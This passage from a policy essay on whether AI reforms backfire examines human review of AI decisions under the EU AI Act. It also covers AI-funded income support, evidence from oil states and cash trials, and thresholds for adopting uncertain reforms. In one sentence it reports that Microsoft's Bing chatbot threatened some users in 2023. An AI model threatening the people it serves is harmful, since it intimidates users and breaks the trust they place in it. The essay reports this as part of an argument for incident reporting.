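Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 cases a year, and an AI system decides 5,000 of them alone. A new rule requires a person to review those 5,000, but the reviewers exercise real judgement in only 20% of them and accept the system's decision in the rest. If nothing else changes, people regain influence over 1,000 cases. But the rule also quietens the office's critics, so the office hands the system another 2,000 cases that officials used to decide. Reviewers exercise real judgement in only 400 of these, so people lose influence over 1,600.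 The offset ratio is 1,600 divided by 1,000, or 1.6, so the rule has backfired. If the office had handed over only 1,000 more cases, the ratio would be 0.8.

If the reviewers exercise real judgement in 60% of cases, people regain influence over 3,000 of the original 5,000. Even if the office automated everything else, people would lose influence over only 2,000 other cases, so the rule could not backfire. With these numbers, a backfire is possible only if reviewers fail to exercise real judgement in more than half of their cases. Better review therefore increases the benefit and also limits the damage if automation spreads.

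Nobody seems to have measured how much automation such rules cause. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. This fits Green's account, but agencies also have a strong reason to automate without any rule, because it saves money. To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of the savings, researchers would have to count automated decisions before and after the rule takes effect, and compare the change with the trend in agencies that the rule does not cover. The postponement of Article 14 leaves time to collect the figures from before it takes effect.

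A crash in 2018 illustrates the claim about blame well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame, since she had apparently been watching a television programme on her phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers, and we should expect people to become inattentive when they watch a machine that nearly always works.

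Reviewers may not accept the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. If the organisation also blames the reviewer, the rule has produced a decision that nobody takes responsibility for.

### What reviewers do to accuracy

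There is far more evidence on accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. At a g of 0.5, the average performance in the better group beats about 69% of performances in the other.

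People with AI did much better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision, as an overseer would.

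Their follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI had an average gain of 0.53 over people alone, and an average loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The loss looks larger than in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap, so the teams have not clearly become worse. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results were much like those of the earlier review, even though almost all the studies were new.

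Both reviews found wide variation. In the newer one, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task than when both worked on all of it. The experiments differed in many other ways, which could also explain this result. If dividing the work does help, having a person check every finished decision is one of the less promising ways to involve them.

An oversight rule should be compared with what the organisation would do without it. Suppose a website has to remove fake reviews and the figures from the experiment apply. Requiring a human reviewer lowers accuracy by four percentage points if the website would otherwise let the AI decide alone, but raises it by 14 points if the website would otherwise rely on unaided staff. A critic who quotes the loss of 0.23 or 0.35 assumes that the organisation would otherwise use whichever of the two performs better alone, which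 is reasonable where the AI is better and cheap, but not everywhere.

The type of objection also depends on the goal of oversight. Under Article 14, the goal is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the objection that reviewers make more errors than they correct is a perversity claim. If the goal is to preserve human influence, the same objection is a jeopardy claim. Even under the Act's goal, average accuracy is an incomplete measure. A reviewer who introduces 40 small mistakes and stops one wrongful arrest has lowered accuracy, but few people would say that the review had failed.

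### Do reviewers defer?

Studies of hiring disagree about how readily people follow an AI system. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose fairly evenly between races when they had neutral AI advice or none. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference about 90% of the time.

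Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found much less deference to AI among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the applicant they chose did well. Some had no AI. Others had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans, and were told which kind they had. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

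Despite this independence, participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model they favoured men. So the first step of Green's argument needs restating. Reviewers do not always defer to a system, but even those who often resist its advice can fail to remove its bias.

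### The power to refuse

A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having. A government that wants to cut off benefits to its opponents can make an AI system do it by changing the settings, but if 500 reviewers have the power to refuse, the government needs all of them to comply. The experiments above would not show this advantage, because no participants were ordered to do something they thought was wrong.

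The effect of oversight rules also depends on how reviewers use their power. In interviews after the European experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Such reviewers would keep some influence for the organisation's staff, but not necessarily for applicants or the public.

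Final authority also gives people less control if the important choices come earlier. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they kept final authority over hiring, but AI tools had helped write the job requirements, draw up the questions for scoring interviews and summarise what candidates said. If the software has defined what a good candidate is, a recruiter who can reject anyone on the shortlist may still have little influence over who gets the job. Many recruiters also felt they had no choice about using AI, because their managers demanded it or applicants were using it too.

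Surati and colleagues also describe a loss of skill, especially among junior recruiters. This could make a harmless rule harmful over time, since people who stop practising a task become worse at checking it, which gives the employer more reason to leave the task to AI. Twenty-two interviews are enough to show that this can happen but not how common it is, and the researchers did not interview recruiters who had never used AI. The loss of skill comes from using AI, which Article 14 does not require, so a critic can blame the rule only for any extra use it encourages.

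The evidence shows that adding a human reviewer to a system that is more accurate than people will often make the results less accurate. It shows at most a partial loss of the influence that review is meant to give people, because reviewers sometimes defer to the system and often get involved too late to change much. No study has measured whether a review rule leaves people with less influence than they would have had without it.

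### Which kinds of review would help

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. On paper, the AI Act covers the first two fairly well, but it deals less well with the circumstances of the job. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act asks providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but neglects design and context as causes of it. An official who knows about the bias may still be too tired or rushed to read the file properly.

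Review time is the easiest part of oversight to cut. In 2025, the University of Michigan's Ford School reported Green's observation that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An official with 400 cases a day and seven working hours has about a minute for each. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's ability to act from whether acting is feasible, which depends on the effort required and the consequences of delay. If a reviewer must write a page to overrule the system but nothing to approve its decision, she will approve more often, whatever her formal powers.

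In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a checklist that addresses more of these problems. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers whether an organisation keeps logs, measures performance, allows appeals, investigates the causes of failures, and lets staff override or suspend the system. Records of overrides make it easier to assign blame fairly, because they show whether reviewers had a real choice. Managers who punished everyone who overruled the system can hardly blame a reviewer for not overruling it.

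A low override rate, such as 1%, may mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the system is very good. An organisation can find out which by planting cases with known errors, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If reviewers catch only 30 of 200 planted errors, or 15%, a rule that relies on them offers little protection. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticises research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial verification tasks or conceptual argument. Planted errors would at least provide figures from real workplaces.

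An agency can still use a respectable-looking review to introduce a bad system, because an individual reviewer can reject a decision but can't stop the agency from using the software. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, then letting the public review the plan and reject it. This would address the way oversight rules could backfire, but it would be slow, and it relies on officials and citizens having enough influence to say no.

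### Who would control the payments?

The worry about income support is that it would make people powerless, which differs from the Poor Law commissioners' objection that relief made people idle. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy with a state that lives on oil revenue. Such a state needs few educated workers and little tax from its citizens, so its rulers can neglect them. Payments funded by AI would keep people fed, but whoever controlled the revenue could cut the payments.

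To show that income support backfires, a critic has to compare it with an equally automated economy that pays nothing. Suppose automation costs a family its wages of $50,000 a year, and the government starts to pay it $30,000. The government can now threaten to cut off the family's whole income, which it could not do before. But without the payment the family would have no income, and the government would still not need the family's taxes or labour, so most of the family's loss of influence comes from automation.

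The payment could still reduce people's influence in two ways. Officials could withhold it from people who protest. Or, just as the offer of a green energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax, the payment could lead voters to accept automation sooner than they otherwise would, and workers would lose the bargaining power they still had. Either harm could outweigh whatever influence people gain from having money.

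### What oil states show

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Ross suggested that oil lets a government tax people less, buy off opponents and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons miss other ways in which oil states differ from other countries. Their *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past, using records that in some cases go back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (2014), by Jørgen Andersen and Ross, re-examined their data and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken over an industry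 whose profits had mostly gone to foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. Private companies would collect the profits from AI first. A government that taxed those companies lightly would be more like an oil state of the 1950s, where foreign companies held much of the power, than like Saudi Arabia today. Norway found oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, but it already had strong institutions and a population used to paying taxes.

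There is better evidence that taxing people makes them demand more of the state. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in a large Congolese city, where the government had chosen at random which of 356 neighbourhoods to tax. People in taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an assessment of the government. This supports one part of the argument, that people who pay less tax may ask less of the state, but it doesn't show that a state which no longer needs taxes would ignore their demands.

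Above all, these studies are about where a government's revenue comes from, not what happens when it shares that revenue equally. Governments funded by oil usually spend the money on public jobs, subsidies and favours, which officials can direct to their supporters. An equal payment to everyone gives officials less discretion over who benefits.

Alaska is the best-known exception. It has saved part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83% said no. Contrary to the dependence argument, the dividend seems to have given people a reason to watch what politicians did with the money. But Alaska has fair elections and a federal government above it, and its people mostly live on wages, so its experience doesn't show how a government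 would treat citizens who had lost all other sources of power.

### What cash trials measure

In the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports that, compared with the $50 group, people who received $1,000 were two percentage points less likely to be working and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower.

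The payment raised recipients' incomes, but lower earnings offset part of the gain. The larger payment was worth $11,400 a year more than the smaller one, and recipients lost $1,500 of that by earning less, so the offset ratio is about 0.13. Some of the lost earnings came from working less, and people may value the extra free time more than the wages.

A trial in Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly is larger and longer. It covers 295 villages, and in 44 of them every adult receives about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found in *Universal Basic Income* (2023) that after roughly two years recipients worked no less overall, although many had moved from paid jobs into their own businesses. The difference between the two results is not surprising, because the Kenyan villagers are far poorer than the Americans and some used the money to buy stock or equipment.

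Neither result measures political power. A woman who works an hour less each week may spend that hour at a council meeting or watching television. The American team studied politics separately, and David Broockman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the payments had little effect on recipients' voting or political views. This is some evidence that money does not make people passive. But a charity made the payments, so recipients had no reason to fear that the state would punish them for opposing it. They also lived among people who still worked and paid taxes, and three years is a short time to become dependent.

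A study in Brazil comes closer to testing dependence on politicians. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues examined the random allocation of rainwater tanks to households in the dry north-east, where local politicians often trade help for votes. They found that households with a tank asked politicians for fewer favours, and that incumbent mayors won fewer votes. A mayor could not take the tank away, so the help made people less dependent. Whether a monthly payment would do the same probably depends on how easily somebody can stop it.

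### Legal entitlements and public ownership

A legal entitlement would make a payment harder to stop, because officials would have to pay everyone the same amount under a published formula. Alaska had such a formula, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money annually regardless of the formula. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but legislators have generally continued to pay less. An ordinary law did not guarantee the payment, but it did prevent the governor from cutting off only his opponents, which would be more dangerous than reducing everyone's payment.

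Public ownership goes further, because it gives people a claim on the companies instead of on the state's goodwill. In 2021 Sam Altman, who helped fund the OpenResearch trial, proposed an American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax, and every adult would receive an equal portion. Citizens would grow richer as AI companies did, without a vote on each year's payment.

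People can own shares without controlling the company, though. If a government agency votes the fund's shares, the agency has the influence. If citizens own shares they can sell, poor people may have to sell them. In 1992, Russia gave almost its whole population vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies. A fund could prevent this by making the shares impossible to sell and letting citizens choose who votes them, but then people couldn't use the shares to raise money in an emergency.

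There is good evidence of a small offset to income, but no evidence that equal payments reduce people's political influence and little that they protect it. To test this, researchers would need to follow people whose main income comes from a government that doesn't rely on their taxes. They would need to find out whether these people complain, organise and vote against it as freely as similar people without the payment, and whether officials respond.

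## Choosing and designing a reform when the evidence is incomplete

Legislators often have to vote on a reform before anyone knows whether it will backfire. Studies of ban-the-box laws still conflict more than a decade after the first bans, and no country has tried a long slowdown of AI development. Waiting for better evidence has consequences too, so a plausible but unproven backfire claim isn't enough on its own to reject a reform.

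### How likely a backfire has to be

Suppose a reform will either work, with a benefit B, or backfire, with a loss L, and that p is the probability that it backfires. Its average value is:

(1 − p)B − pL

The reform is worth adopting if this is more than zero, which is true when:

p < B/(B + L)

Suppose the benefit if a reform works (B) is 10 and the loss if it backfires (L) is 30. The reform is then worth adopting only if the chance of a backfire is below 10/40, or 25%. A critic who shows that the chance is 15% has raised a real worry, but the reform is still worth 4 on average. At 35% it is worth −4 on average, and legislators should reject it even though it will probably succeed. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis.

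The threshold depends on the size of the loss, L, which reformers can often reduce more easily than they can settle an argument about p. If a trial or an expiry date would stop a harmful reform early and cut L to 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or 67%. A reform that is too risky to make permanent may therefore be reasonable to try temporarily.

Doing nothing may also be costly. If people will lose influence worth H without the reform, the reform only has to do better than −H, and the condition becomes:

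p < (B + H)/(B + L)

With H = 4 and the original L of 30, the threshold is 14/40, or 35%, assuming all three numbers are measured as changes from today. An analyst who has already compared the reform with what would happen without it would have a benefit of 14 and a loss of 26. The first formula would then give the same 35%, and adding H again would count it twice.

Once H rises to L, the threshold reaches 100%, and any reform with some chance of working looks worth trying. This is the argument from imminent danger in algebraic form, so an estimate of H needs as much evidence as an estimate of p.

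### What the formula leaves out

Many reforms neither work nor backfire. Suppose a reform has a 20% chance of backfiring, a 40% chance of having no effect, and a 40% chance of succeeding. The chance of a backfire is below the 25% threshold, but the reform's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or −2. Someone who applies the formula without allowing for the chance of no effect will approve too many reforms.

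The formula also adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people. If a review rule gives officials 10 units of influence and takes 8 from benefit claimants, the total rises, but the claimants can fairly complain. Averages are a better guide for a legislature that takes many small risks than for one that takes a single enormous risk, because the second legislature can't make up a permanent loss on its next attempt.

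The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance of a backfire. Nobody has a record of how often measures like an AI pause backfire, so any figure is a judgement. But people can use the threshold without agreeing on p. If one legislator puts p at 20% and another at 50%, they will disagree about a permanent law with a threshold of 25%, but both should support a trial with a threshold of 67%.

### Hirschman's advice to reformers

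At the end of his article for The American Prospect, Hirschman advises reformers to expect opponents to argue perversity, futility and jeopardy, and to make their proposals less vulnerable to those arguments. They should also check for themselves whether a reform would damage other goals. Economic growth and greater equality, for example, often require different policies, and reformers who admit this are more likely to find a combination that does little harm to either.

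Hirschman thought the search for a reform's possible dangers could go too far. His example was the memorandum on child support, in which fathers might take unrecorded jobs or disappear to another state. He applied the economists' rule that people should stop searching when further searching is unlikely to be worth the time and effort. A reformer busy imagining dangers may miss the ones that are emerging, and even the longest list will leave some out. Hirschman found these omissions less disturbing than they sound, because people also can't foresee the remedies they will think of later.

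Reformers can apply his rule by working out how common an evasion would have to be to change the decision. Suppose fathers pay an average of $100 a month without wage withholding. With withholding, those who stay in recorded jobs pay $150 and those who evade it pay nothing. Total payments fall only if more than a third of fathers evade. The reformers can then stop adding to the list and find out whether the likely share is closer to 3% or 30%.

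In his 1991 book, Hirschman also advised people to assess the risks of both action and inaction and to guard against both as far as possible, since nobody can know either for certain. Critics of a reform tend to dwell on L and its supporters on H, so a legislator who hears only one side will usually get a threshold that is too low or too high.

### When small steps correct mistakes

Hirschman is confident that governments can correct backfires by moving in small steps, but this works only if the effects are visible, policymakers learn of them before the harm has grown too large, and somebody is able and willing to reverse the policy.

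A low default contribution rate for pensions meets these conditions fairly well. Payroll records show what each worker contributes, a few years at a low rate do limited damage, and the employer can raise the rate. Ban-the-box laws are easy to repeal, but their effects on employment have proved hard to detect.

The conditions seem to hold much less well for gradual disempowerment. Nobody has an agreed measure of human influence, and a lot can change before a policy is reviewed. Suppose an agency lets AI decide 10% of its cases and the share doubles every year. By the time legislators review the policy after three years, AI decides 80% of the cases, and many of the officials who knew how to decide them have left. The legislators can still change the law, but the agency may no longer have the staff to carry it out.

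Legislators may also find it harder to change the law later. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, points out that a new industry gains political standing as it grows in the market. A rule that is easy to pass now may face a much stronger opponent in five years. This is only a tendency, since tobacco companies were rich and well connected and still lost many of their battles with regulators. But legislators can't assume they will have the same choices later.

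Small steps are therefore a poor safeguard against the spread of AI itself, though they may still be a good one against mistakes in the rules. Their value depends on how much of the harm would remain after repeal. A reporting requirement that proves useless wastes some staff time, but if a long American slowdown lets a less accountable rival take the lead, ending the slowdown doesn't restore the old position. In that case, an expiry date would do little to reduce L, and the threshold would stay close to 25%.

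### Why irreversibility counts on both sides

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, showed that irreversibility can be a reason either to act early or to wait. People who worry about irreversible harm usually conclude that society should act early, since the damage acid rain does to a lake, for example, may be permanent. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if acid rain turns out to matter less than people feared, which is a reason to wait for more information.

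In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant, at a cost it can't recover. The harm done by each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably. Under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the government would act as soon as this harm reached a certain level. Pindyck found that it should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ depends on the interest rate and on how uncertain the future is. With an interest rate of 4%, yearly swings of about 20% and no trend, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice that level.

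The persistence of the pollution has the opposite effect. If a pollutant never faded, instead of fading by 4% a year, the level at which the government should act would halve. With these numbers the two effects cancel exactly. With others, either could be larger, so knowing that something is irreversible isn't enough to decide whether to hurry.

Sims, an economist who has studied the same problem, writes that the reasons for waiting often have the larger effect. He includes both sunk costs and political inflexibility among those reasons. If lawmakers hesitate because a law would be hard to repeal, reformers can give them less reason to wait by making it easier to repeal.

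Researchers also disagree about whether we learn about AI's dangers by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if people learn about its dangers as time passes. Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, pointed out that people may learn about harms mainly by using AI. That generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the decision.

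Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator limit how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and revise the limit as evidence comes in. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. If such a company chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably seen a reason for caution that society would share, so the regulator doesn't need to intervene. They prove that no other type of rule does better in the worst case. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the limit later, which isn't true of most promises governments make about technology.

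However, the model has one company, one regulator and no foreign rival that could gain when the limit slows the company down. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. Their proof supports speed limits in a country that has a comfortable lead or an agreement with its rivals, but it doesn't address the displacement claim.

### Pilots, stages, expiry dates and warning signs

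Wisconsin's scheme to take child support out of wages was in effect a pilot, because other states could see the results before Congress required such withholding nationwide in the Family Support Act of 1988. But a pilot can mislead people about a larger reform. A father could avoid Wisconsin's scheme by moving to another state, which would help him much less under a national law, so the pilot would have made evasion look like a bigger problem than it would be nationally. Similarly, Congress would learn little about a national limit on AI development from a limit in one state, because companies can move between states far more easily than between countries.

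A pilot is also a waste of time if its results can't affect the decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, similarly argues that a pilot has value only if it improves what the company can do when it decides. A trial also needs a firm limit on its size. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo considered developers who stay just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. They found that without a hard quota, the result for society could be arbitrarily bad. By August 2027, European countries are each supposed to have at least one "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try out AI systems under supervision, so the question of limits will soon be a practical one there.

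The EU's AI Act is also an example of staged adoption. According to the European Parliament's timeline, bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most other rules in August 2026. This gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but it is easiest to postpone the hardest stage. The European Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August, and published the first standard only in October 2026. By then legislators had postponed the high-risk rules, including those on human oversight. The early stages also provide little evidence about the later ones, because a ban on a few practices doesn't show how well an official will review an AI system's advice.

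Expiry dates are meant to force legislators to look at the evidence again, but they also let one senator with a separate demand endanger a law whatever the evidence about its effects. In 2015 Congress passed a ten-year law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that a long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul insists that it include a provision on speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities wanted the protections extended to 2035, and that a stopgap would extend them only until 11 December 2026.

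An expiry date raised the threshold from 25% to 67% on the assumption that legislators would keep a good law and drop a bad one. Suppose instead that they drop 40% of good laws and keep 40% of bad ones. If a good law that lapses has no lasting benefit, the expected benefit falls from 10 to 6. If a bad law that survives does its full damage of 30, the expected loss rises from 5 to 15. The threshold is then 6/21, or about 29%, only slightly above the 25% for a permanent law.

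An agreed warning sign is a measurement that triggers a rule when it reaches a level fixed in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used one, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a sign is easy to check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that computing power can be a poor guide to danger, but defends it as perhaps the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The order was also weak because a later president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

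A warning sign that people are losing influence would have to rely on a more direct measure of that influence. An agency could agree to stop automating if its reviewers missed more than half of the errors planted in their cases. A slowdown could end if the best foreign model was less than a month behind the best American one. Both sides should agree on the threshold, and on who measures it, before they know which side the result will favour. Otherwise each side can explain away an awkward result, as both the reformers and the critics of reform whom Hirschman described tended to do.

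A law can also be written to expire when a warning sign appears, meaning that a named measurement crosses a set threshold. This gives legislators less to bargain over than a fixed expiry date, which makes them argue about everything again. It works only if the measurement is hard to manipulate and available in time. Public rankings, for example, would not include a rival's unreleased models.

### When a demand for evidence becomes a way to delay

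These devices all collect evidence while limiting the damage. Calls for more evidence before taking any action are different, and they have a bad history. Casper and colleagues quote three examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 members of Congress used similar language against a California AI bill.

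The resemblance, like Hirschman's collection of perversity arguments, is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling. The doctor's demand was unreasonable because there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. Whether the evidence about AI is as strong depends on the danger.

Casper and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that rules affect how much evidence exists. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies often have a legal reason not to write such reports, because a document that describes a danger may later help someone who sues them. A government that waits for evidence may wait indefinitely if companies hold that evidence and have good reasons to keep it private.

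Casper and colleagues separate limits on what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as registering models, reporting incidents and allowing outside assessments. Lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting requirement, which would provide some of the missing evidence and do little harm if it proved useless. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is probably right for large developers. Outside assessments are a heavier burden, especially for small companies, so they need a little more justification.

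Companies dominate the evidence that does reach American regulators less than one might fear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on possible AI rules and found that businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But public comments can't replace information that only a developer has, such as how often its staff saw a model misbehave.

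More research is sometimes worth waiting for, even when the delay reduces a reform's benefit. In the example with B = 10 and L = 30, a study might show for certain whether the reform will backfire, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 8. If the chance of a backfire is 20%, acting now is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. If the chance is only 5%, acting now is worth 8 and waiting 7.6. A critic who asks for a study is therefore giving good advice in the first case, but following the same advice in the second would do slight harm, and more if the study is inconclusive or late.

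People who ask for delay in good faith should be able to say which result would change their mind, who will produce it and by when, and what will protect people in the meantime. Europe's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI meets only part of this test. It sets new dates, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has merely given itself more time. Raposo thinks the rules demand too much, while others want them sooner. If agencies don't use the time to collect figures on automation and human review, the two sides will have the same argument in December 2027 without any more evidence.
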